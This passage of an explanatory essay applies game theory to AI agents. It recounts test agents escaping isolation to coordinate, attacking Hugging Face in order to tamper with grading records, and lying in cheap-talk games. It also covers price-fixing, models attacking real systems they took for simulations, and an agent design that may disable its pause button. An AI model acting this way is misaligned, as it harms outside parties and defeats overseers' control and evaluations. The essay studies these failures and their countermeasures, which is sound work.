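Comparative advantage also shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking everything. Suppose an AI and people are dividing 100, the AI would win a war 95% of the time, and war would destroy 2. The AI expects 93.1 from a war and people expect 4.9. Both would gain from a peaceful deal, but Nash's bargaining solution gives people only 5.9. If each side had an even chance of winning and war destroyed 20, the same solution would give each side 50. Contract rights might therefore preserve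 peace while leaving people with very little.

Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation ends if an AI becomes powerful enough to win while losing almost nothing and has no use for human labour. They think this would take an extraordinarily powerful AI, and suggest making an attack more damaging to the AI, for instance with a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Like the Dead Hand, such a system could go off by mistake. *Will AI and humanity go to war*, an online introduction to Goldstein's earlier paper, includes a more pessimistic comparison with ants, for whom working out how to negotiate with humans would be a small part of the problem of surviving.

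### Agents that protect human power

People may have little to bargain with later, so developers could try to build agents that don't bargain against them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent whose only objective is to preserve and increase people's ability to reach their goals, whatever those goals are. The agent doesn't try to learn what anyone currently wants.

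The agent measures a person's power by how likely they would be to achieve each of many possible goals. In the version Heitzig and Potham tested, it squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. Squaring favours reliable choices over chancy ones. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has a total of 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, can reach each of four goals half the time, giving a total of 4 × ¼ = 1, or zero bits.

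When the agent adds up power across people, it gives more weight to those who have little. It will not reduce anyone's power from one bit to zero to help someone who already has at least one bit, however large that person's gain. It also maximises "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the one that scores best, in case the measure has left out something important.

In this design, the agent uses commitments to give people more power, whereas the driver who throws away the steering wheel uses one to limit the other driver's choices. The agent assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, so it can increase their power by ruling actions out. Suppose it offers a person two buttons that lead to different goals. If the buttons have no labels, the person reaches the intended goal half the time. Squaring that probability and adding the results for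 the two goals gives 2 × ¼ = ½, or minus one bit. If the agent labels the buttons and binds itself to follow the labels, the person gets whichever goal they choose, which is worth one bit.

The same objective makes the agent ask before it acts. In a simple case where people err 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation twice before obeying an order. Heitzig and Potham also trained an agent in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from most of the grid. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. This task is much simpler than negotiating over a power grid.

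An agent of this kind has no use for money or territory of its own, so it has no reason to threaten anyone to get them. It may still become more powerful than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It may also deceive people about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them into a bad equilibrium.

The agent accepts being switched off less readily than the robot in the off-switch game, which deferred to a person who knew better. Heitzig and Potham find that if the agent has a pause button and a destroy button, it will generally keep only the pause button working, because destroying the agent would permanently deprive people of its help. It may disable the pause button too if it estimates that its help is very useful. That estimate depends on the agent's own model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could make the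 model convenient but inaccurate.

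## What happens when hundreds of agents act in one place?

The traders, drivers and bargainers considered so far mostly faced one or two others they could identify. When hundreds of programs share a market or a network, each responds mainly to the combined effect of the rest. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. By the regulators' account, a fund manager had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. That raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Each program followed its instructions, and none was meant to cause a crash. An automatic five-second pause in trading was enough to steady prices.

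Those programs could affect each other only through the market. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test found a way to talk to each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a piece of software to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages on an internal service they all used. In less than a week they sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was one of several incidents that year in which models reached real systems during tests.

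*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Most were far too long for a person to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The counts of motives are therefore rough.

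The agents had used a message board before. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used the same service to message each other in May, and agents compromised it before an outage in early July. OpenAI paused some tests, switched to a fresh copy of the service and restarted on 7 July. By the following night the agents had a new board, and three hours after its first message, 53 of them had posted more than 1,000 times.

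Most agents that came to the board had tasks they could not do. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper, which describes a check on how an agent obtained its flag, and they expected to fail that check. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs, which might show how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include the check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

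Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 were interested in the grader, 89 in task solutions or records of other runs, 25 in carrying out an assignment from another agent, and 21 in helping their peers.

Many of the assignments came from one agent that had an unusually long time left to run. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began to hand out work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work from this agent, either directly or through others.

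The agents also invented rules for working together. They named owners for shared resources and announced holds and vetoes to keep others from interfering. When the owner of one shared file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically, which gave them the stable identities that reputations depend on.

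Some agents risked their own runs for the group, because learning about the test system often took an experiment that could crash the run of whichever agent tried it. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left, and told those that had already seen an illegitimate flag that they had no score to lose. One volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back. Another agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining time budget, but agreed after others urged it to. But the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10%. An agent that expects to fail anyway needs to care only slightly about others to take such a risk, so we can't tell from these cases how much the agents would have given up for each other.

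Few agents declined to take part. One judged the attack malicious and stayed away. Another refused to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A peer vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent obeyed. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

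For more than a day, only about a fifth of the agents on the board took part in the attack or the preparations for it. Early on 11 July, one agent found a much more effective way in, and another posted instructions. A hundred agents joined in one hour that morning, and by late afternoon around 90% of those on the board were taking part. At about 01:30 the next day, hundreds of agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July.

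### A game against the crowd

If each of 1,200 agents can either attack or not, a payoff table like the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma needs 2¹²⁰⁰ cells, a number with 362 digits. A modeller can avoid this by using a *mean field game*, which treats the players as interchangeable and each one as too small to make a noticeable difference alone. Each player then needs to predict only what the population as a whole will do. To find an equilibrium, the modeller guesses how many players will be acting at each moment, works out every player's best response to that guess, and adds up the responses. The guess is an equilibrium if the total matches it. Otherwise, the modeller adjusts the guess and tries again.

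*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) applies this method to the July incident. The model starts with an agent that is already on the board, so it has a correct flag that it obtained in the wrong way. The agent must decide whether and when to attack. A pass is worth 1 and a fail is worth 0.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent's belief, as a probability, that the grader checks how it got the flag |
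| η | The perceived hazard: the rate at which an attacker expects to be caught and score 0 |
| ψ | The rate at which one attacker can expect to alter its own record so that it passes the check |
| εaM | The group's contribution |

The group's contribution has three parts, *M*, *a* and *ε*. *M* is the number of agents on the board divided by the number that ever join it. The parameter *a* measures how quickly each attacker brings closer a general method of altering records, which would then work for everyone. The weight *ε*, between 0 and 1, is how much an agent cares about the benefit to the others.

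An agent that does nothing passes only if the grader doesn't check, so its expected score is 1 − π. Suppose it attacks for a very short time t instead. With probability ψt it fixes its own record, which raises its expected score from 1 − π to 1, a gain of π. It also values its help to the group at εaMπt, since every agent on the board would gain π from a general method. But with probability ηt it gets caught and loses the 1 − π it already had. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if

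π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η.

Solving for π gives the threshold

π** = η/(η + ψ + εaM),

where M is now the size of the board at its fullest.

Suppose η is 1 and the other two terms, ψ and εaM, add up to 1. The threshold is then 1/2. An agent that is 70% sure of the check will attack, because its expected gain of 0.7 × 1 is greater than its expected loss of 0.3 × 1. If better security cuts the sum of ψ and εaM to 0.1, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The same agent now stays out, because its expected gain is 0.07 and its expected loss is still 0.3.

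Graber proves that if π is no higher than the threshold, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody attacks. Above the threshold, at least one agent attacks, provided that it runs while the board is full enough. How many others attack depends on how the sum is split between ψ and εaM. If each is 0.5, an agent's own ability justifies an attack once π is above 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and every agent attacks at some point. When π is between 0.5 and 0.67, attacking is worthwhile only while the board is crowded, so some agents may attack while others never do.

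### Records that agents cannot alter

In this model, a more credible check makes an attack more likely. An agent that is certain nobody will check has no reason to hide what it did. A developer could therefore prevent the attack by announcing that the grader ignores how agents get their answers, but a test that can't detect cheating loses much of its purpose.

Graber prefers to prevent the agents from altering the record. If neither a single attacker nor the whole group can alter it, ψ and a are both zero, and the threshold becomes η/η = 1. Attacking is then never worthwhile for an agent that has any doubt about the check and sees some risk in attacking. The developer doesn't need to know how strongly the agents believe in the check, how much they care about each other, or how great they think the risk is. Developers can protect the record with ordinary security engineering, by keeping logs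 that nobody can edit and storing them where the agents have no access.

Graber admits that this result is nearly true by definition, because agents in the model attack only to alter the record. Making records unalterable removes that incentive but not others. For example, of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 44 showed signs of simply exploring whatever they could reach.

The agents also have to know that they can't alter the record, since they act on what they expect. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that erased an earlier entry from its real transcript. But at least a fifth showed a clear interest in tampering, and some edited files that they suspected the grader would never read, in case it helped. Agents may therefore attack a secure log in the same way as an insecure one if they believe they can alter it.

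For the same reason, OpenAI could not have prevented the attack just by switching on the check described in the published paper. The agents already believed the check was on, and their decision depended on that belief.

The remaining option is to raise η by making detection more likely. For example, a developer can plant decoy credentials that no legitimate task needs and that trigger an alarm when used. If ψ and εaM sum to 1, a hazard of 1 is enough to deter an agent that is 50% sure of the check, but deterring one that is 90% sure takes a hazard of 9. A developer who relies on detection therefore has to know something about what the agents believe. Graber also expects the deterrent to fade if agents watch their peers attack for days without consequences, as they did in July.

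### Why a rush need not be a bank run

Hundreds of agents joining within a day looks like the bank run discussed earlier, in which each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. Economists call actions *strategic complements* when one player's action makes the same action more attractive to others, and *strategic substitutes* when it makes the action less attractive. In the earlier examples, the firms that chose quantities were playing a game of substitutes, since each cut its output when the other raised its own, while the firms that set prices were playing a game of complements.

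In Graber's base model, attacks are substitutes over the relevant range of beliefs. With each extra attacker, somebody finds a general method sooner, and agents that never attacked then benefit as much as those that did.

In a simplified example, an agent is 60% sure of the check. If it attacks, it has a 20% chance of getting caught and a separate 50% chance of fixing its own record. F is the chance that others find a general method before the agent's run ends. Waiting is worth 0.4 + 0.6F, and attacking is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × (1 − F)).

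| Number of other attackers | F | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 10% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Many | 80% | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The agent should attack when few others do and leave the attacking to them when many do. To check whether the base model has a second equilibrium, as the bank run did, Graber started the calculation once with nobody attacking and once with everybody attacking. Across thousands of parameter combinations, both starting points led to the same result wherever the calculations settled.

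A rush can still happen, because news can reach everyone at the same time. When it starts to rain, pedestrians open their umbrellas at about the same time because of the rain, not because others have opened theirs. In the incident, each discovery that agents posted on the board made attacking more effective for all of them. In the model, that raises ψ and lowers the threshold. Suppose η is 1 and the group's contribution is negligible. If a discovery raises ψ from 0.25 to 1, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and every agent with a belief between 0.5 and 0.8 now has a reason to attack, even if no other agent attacks.

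This shows that a rush doesn't require complements, but the agents in July may not have seen each other's attacks as substitutes. In a game of substitutes, agents should be tempted to free-ride, but Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of that. Agents often took on a share of the work without much thought about whether it would help their own task. The agent that carried on partly because its peers were doing it was reasoning more like a depositor in a bank run.

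Complements also appear in the model when Graber lets the attackers make the discoveries themselves. More attackers then find better methods sooner, which makes attacking more worthwhile. These discoveries can't start an attack, because nobody searches for them until somebody attacks, but they can keep one going among agents whose beliefs were too weak to start it. Any measure that works by changing what agents believe therefore has to be in place before an attack begins. In about 9% of the parameter combinations Graber tried for this version, the two starting points led to different results. However, the equilibria that best resembled the incident disappeared when he used shorter time steps.

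### What the model fails to fit

The investigators published a timeline showing when each of 1,206 agents first read the board, joined the attack and stopped running. Graber fed the arrival and stopping times into the model and compared the attack it produced with the real one. The last column below describes a later version of the model, in which agents hold different beliefs and the times of six discoveries come from the record.

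| | Incident | Base model | Varied beliefs, known discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the board that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking in the day or so before the rush | 22%, steady | No steady level | 21%, steady |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Share attacking after the rush | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Attackers' time left on arrival, relative to others' | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

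The base model gets little right beyond the approximate total and hour of the rush. All its agents share one belief and see the same news, so too many of them cross the threshold at the same time. An S-shaped curve with three adjustable parameters and no theory behind it fits the growth of the attack better than the model, which has five.

Varying the beliefs helps a great deal, bringing the typical error down to about half that of the S-shaped curve. In the later version, each discovery doubles ψ, and the six discoveries lower the threshold from 91% to 83%, 71%, 56%, 38%, 24% and 14%. Agents that are more than 91% sure of the check attack from the beginning, which produces the steady fifth. Agents that are less than 14% sure never attack, and the rest join in stages as the threshold falls below their beliefs.

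The agents in the later version don't influence each other, so Graber accepts that it is no longer really a game. It also takes the times of the discoveries as given, which the S-shaped curve does not, and its spread of beliefs comes from fitting the model to the attack. Comparing those beliefs with the agents' written reasoning would test them, but the published timeline contains only times. No version that matches the rest of the record also reproduces the 92% who were attacking after the rush. In the model, an agent that starts attacking never stops, but 28 of the 684 recorded attackers stopped while they were still running.

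Above all, the model can't explain where the discoveries came from. When Graber let them arrive at a rate proportional to the number of attackers, the breakthrough typically came 11 hours after the rush it was supposed to cause. A version with many small discoveries did worse, with a typical delay of 20 hours, because agents that expected better methods waited for others to find them.

A few agents made the discoveries. The agent that found the first working Hugging Face credentials also made the breakthrough that set off the rush, and it had been looking for credentials because another agent wanted them. Graber describes three tiers. About a dozen agents made discoveries and directed others, around a hundred reproduced the results and packaged them for general use, and roughly 700 used them to attack. A mean field game treats its players as small and interchangeable, which reasonably describes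 only the 700. Mathematicians have developed versions with a few major players alongside the crowd, but Graber leaves that model for later work. Even the 700 may not have been interchangeable, since some were following orders, and the published data don't show which.

If so much depends on a dozen agents, stopping them early might achieve more than deterring hundreds of followers. The incident offers only weak evidence for this. An AI classifier labelled eleven agents as the attack's main coordinators. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, and the attack then faded. But hundreds of other agents stopped at about the same time, and the search had turned up little about the grader, so the attack may have ended for other reasons.

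## How do today's AI agents play?

Graber had to assume what the agents in the July incident stood to gain. In a laboratory game, researchers set the payoffs themselves, so they can compare a model's moves with an equilibrium worked out beforehand.

### Announcements and broken promises

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six well-known games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and say. The agents then announced their intended actions in turn, as cheap talk, before each chose an action. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5.

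Shi and colleagues counted an announcement as broken if the action differed from it. They counted the break as premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement.

| Model | A game where it mostly kept its word | A game where it often broke it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link (15.3% broken) | Diner's Dilemma (96.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link (0%) | Volunteer's Dilemma (61.9%) |
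| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons (10.2%) | El Farol Bar (98.6%) |

None of the three models was simply honest or dishonest. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent gains little by misleading the others. An agent has much more reason to mislead them in the Diner's Dilemma.

In that game, five diners split a bill equally. In the experiment, the expensive meal is worth 5 more to the diner than the cheap one and adds 6 to the bill. A diner who orders it pays only a fifth of the extra cost, or 1.2, and so gains 3.8 whatever the others order. But if all five order it, each gets 5 more in value and pays 6 more, so their payoffs fall from 3 to 2. Everyone ordering the expensive meal is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. Announcements shouldn't help, because all diners want the others to order the cheap meal, no matter what they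 plan to order themselves.

GPT-5.2 played the equilibrium. Its agents typically promised to order the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one, and earned exactly 2. Groups of Llama agents broke their word just as often, in 98.4% of cases, but they promised to order the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 on average. So we can't tell from the share of broken promises whether agents are exploiting each other.

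In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their word most, they planned over 90% of the breaks in advance. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. It planned only 4.5% of its breaks there. An agent does best to back out once another agent offers to volunteer, so late changes of mind make sense.

The design may have raised the premeditation rate. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which hints that the two could differ. The agent saw its plan again at both later steps, which made it easy to follow. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect what happens inside the network. Every model received the same prompts, so the experiment can't show how much the wording matters.

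An agent's results depend on its opponents. Shi and colleagues also placed one agent among four that ran on a different model. The first two columns of figures below show average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when the lone agent announced first. The last column shows how often the lone agent would have to order the cheap meal to produce those payoffs if the other four always ordered the expensive one.

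| Group | Lone agent's payoff | Others' payoff | Lone agent's cheap orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama among four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% |
| Llama among four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% |
| Claude among four GPT-5.2 agents | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

Llama seems to have treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. When Llama heard everyone else's announcement before making its own, its payoff among GPT-5.2 agents dropped to 0.23, presumably because it acted on more false promises.

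Claude and GPT-5.2 became more honest with each other but no more cooperative. In the first round, both usually promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, both announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4, but their payoffs stayed at 2. When GPT-5.2 agents played only against each other, they went against at least 90% of their announcements in every round, so testing a model against copies of itself may not show how it will treat a different model.

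These gaps were large only in the Diner's Dilemma, where trusting the other players transfers money directly to them. The gaps reached 0.45 in the Public Goods game and were even smaller in most of the other games.

### How models bargain

Bargaining theory makes sharper predictions. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) starts from a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which two sides take turns proposing a split. Suppose they are dividing 100, and the prize loses 10% of its value with each refusal. The first side should ask for about 52.6, which leaves 47.4 for the other. If the other side refused, it could at best demand 52.6 for itself in the next round, when that share would be worth 10% less, or 47.4. It gains nothing by refusing, so it accepts at once. A more patient first side could ask for more. If the prize lost only 5% of its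 value per round for the first side, and still 10% for the other, the first side could ask for about 69.

Some delay can be sensible when a buyer has private information, because refusing an offer may show that the goods aren't worth much to it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models with an equilibrium that takes this into account. In simulated negotiations over supply contracts, the models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, close to the predicted 100%, but took an average of 2.98 rounds instead of the predicted 1.25. If each round reduced the value by 10%, the extra rounds would waste about 17% of it. How the agents split the value depended on which company made the model and how patient the prompt told the agent to be.

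Agents can miss a worthwhile deal without making a mistake. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and seller each privately know what the item is worth to them, generally no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade* refers to this theorem in discussing why even its strongest agents missed some gains from trade.

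Models vary more in the *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. If both care only about money, the proposer offers almost nothing and the other accepts. People usually offer much more and often reject low offers. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found that some models came close to the theoretical prediction, some behaved more like people, and others offered more than half. Proposers also offered more when told that the other player was human, so changing one word in the description of that player can affect the split.

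Models can be more generous or cautious than people and still bargain about as well. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) tested 216 people, several frontier models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading game. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, even though other players often refused them. Within their own groups, people and language models earned about the same, though the models made more conservative offers.

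Prompts can also affect how well agents negotiate. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and ran over 180,000 negotiations between the agents. According to MIT Sloan, warmth was associated with better outcomes, as it often is among people. A more recent Yale analysis covers 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, but the university did not name the models or the winner in its announcement, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

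An agent can also lose its user's money by ignoring instructions. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone listed at about $1,000, but whose agent agreed to pay $900. In the same research, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than if the two agents had been equally capable.

### Markets run by agents

A market can work well even if its members bargain badly. In a *double auction*, buyers and sellers all post offers, and anyone can accept one. Suppose four buyers value an item at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9. At any price between 6 and 7, exactly two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, and their total gain is 10, the largest possible. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium. Human traders in experiments tend to find it within a few rounds, even though they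 don't know each other's values or costs.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models didn't always converge to the equilibrium and didn't get as close to it as human markets did. A company that replaced the human traders in an auction with AI agents therefore couldn't assume that the auction would work as well as before.

Models also sometimes stay in markets where they are losing money. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets where sellers, like car mechanics, know more than customers about what the customers need. Sellers instructed to care about overall efficiency often served customers at a loss, although they could have earned 0 by staying out. Some customers kept coming back even though they would also have been better off staying out. Neither behavior is a best reply, so these markets weren't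 in equilibrium. Compared with people in the same setup, more agents took part, but their trade was concentrated on fewer sellers.

These goods were imaginary, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees and then negotiated for them without consulting them again. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought a snowboard that the employee it represented already owned.

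Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, on average, half the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

The people hardly noticed the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A user may therefore have trouble learning from experience that a rival has a better agent.

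Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. This is consistent with the theory of strategic delegation, in which aggressive instructions help only if the rival knows about them. In this experiment the instructions were private. The experiment was small, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

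Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a larger follow-up, supports the same conclusion. In it, agents traded books for employees in six offices. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with other models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The agents' main weakness was how little they knew about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent could predict which of two books its user would prefer with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

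Both markets were friendly, and the participants were colleagues. Agents in open commerce will meet sellers who try to manipulate them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides an open-source simulation for studying this, in which customers' agents search, negotiate and pay.

Sellers' agents may also cooperate against buyers. In the earlier example, two shops each charge 4 and earn 32 in equilibrium, but would each earn 36 if both charged 6. If they set prices only once, this higher price isn't an equilibrium, because either shop could cut its price to 4.5 and earn 40.5. If they set prices every week, they can keep the price at 6 for the same reason that the traders could cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When a price cut leads both to charge 4 from then on, charging 6 is an equilibrium as long as the chance of another week is at least 53%. An agent that keeps prices high may therefore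 be playing the game well for its owner, even when this is illegal. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing during a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. This single case doesn't show how often agents would fix prices, or whether they would do so with real customers.

### A player who doubts that its moves count

A model in a test may suspect that nothing it does has real consequences. Game theorists say that two situations belong to the same *information set* if the player can't tell them apart. A model that can't tell a test from real use has to follow the same strategy in both, so it behaves in the test as it would in real use. If it can tell them apart, even roughly, its strategy can differ between them.

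Suppose a harmful action would earn an agent g by completing its task. Let h be how much the agent minds the harm if it is real, and let s be the probability it gives to being in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt. The action is worthwhile for the agent if

g > (1 − s)h.

If g is 10 and h is 100, the agent acts only if s is above 0.9. So an agent that cares a lot about harm may still behave badly because it is confident that the harm isn't real.

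Training can make an agent too confident that it is in a simulation. If 99 in 100 of its training environments were simulated, it might start with s at 0.99. A clue that is 20 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation would lower s to about 0.83, and the agent would stop. But if 999 in 1,000 had been simulated, the same clue would leave s at about 0.98, and the agent would carry on.

Suspicion can also make an agent behave better. The receiver in the trust game returned the money because it might have been in a simulation that decided whether it would be trusted. Let c be what the agent expects to lose if it misbehaves in such a test. It now acts only if

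g > (1 − s)h + sc.

| Agent | h | c | Takes the harmful action if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds real harm, sees the test as a harmless exercise | 100 | 0 | s is above 90% |
| Hardly minds real harm, fears failing the test | 5 | 100 | s is below about 5% |

Both agents gain 10 from the action. If they recognise whether they are in a laboratory or the real world, the first looks dangerous only in the laboratory and the second only in the real world. A tester who records only their actions could easily deploy the wrong one.

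### Four tests that reached the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which models mistook a real environment for part of a test. An outside partner had built exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a flag. The prompts didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

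| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | A simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered a real company's user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
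| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine | Part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was wrong to think it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the results of only 1% of its actions as evidence of real systems. It described the results of 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

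Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When the model saw stronger signs that the situation was real just before it committed to publishing the package, it wrote that its target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%. But it still went after targets outside the test about 45% of the time, about as often as before. It gave up its planned route entirely only when a line of output included an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays.

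In the formula, this could be an agent for which real harm is only slightly worse than failing. With g at 10, h at 10.5 and c at 0, it acts unless it is more than 95% sure that the target is real. The model may also have acted on different beliefs from the ones it stated. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described a question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. As in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, what a model writes depends partly on who it expects to read it.

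Another result doesn't fit any version of the formula. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. In standard game theory, a player acts on what it knows, regardless of how recently it learned it.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. A record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference, as the model still engaged with the target in about two thirds of replays. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A direct instruction cut it to zero. The model was unsure which moves the rules allowed, so more realistic surroundings wouldn't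 have helped.

The other two models lacked a good way to stop. The research model's target had shut down, and the early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. This one extra move, which is easy for a test designer to provide, changed the model's behavior more reliably than most of the added evidence about reality did.

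### What a simulated replica can measure

Anthropic hadn't foreseen behaviour this severe from its pre-release tests. It has since built replicas of the incidents, in which an exercise can be solved only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

In all its harmful runs, Mythos 5 believed the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of them, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people it met were bots or actors. These figures cover only runs that ended in harm, so they don't show how often models suspect a test in general.

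The models in the replicas were also right that they were in a simulation. Anthropic can count how often a model acts recklessly after reaching that conclusion correctly, but the models in the incidents reached it wrongly. A perfect replica would solve this problem by putting the test and the real case in the same information set, so that the model could not tell them apart. Such a replica is hard to build, partly because other AI systems write the messages that supposedly come from humans, and a model may notice.

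Comparisons between models within a replica are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in these runs, so 82% isn't an estimate of what Mythos 5 would do at work. But all the models faced the same kind of pressure, which makes it more likely that the newer ones really are less reckless, though Anthropic has reservations about the exact ranking. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack in its simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, but that doesn't establish what they would do among hundreds of peers that were already attacking.

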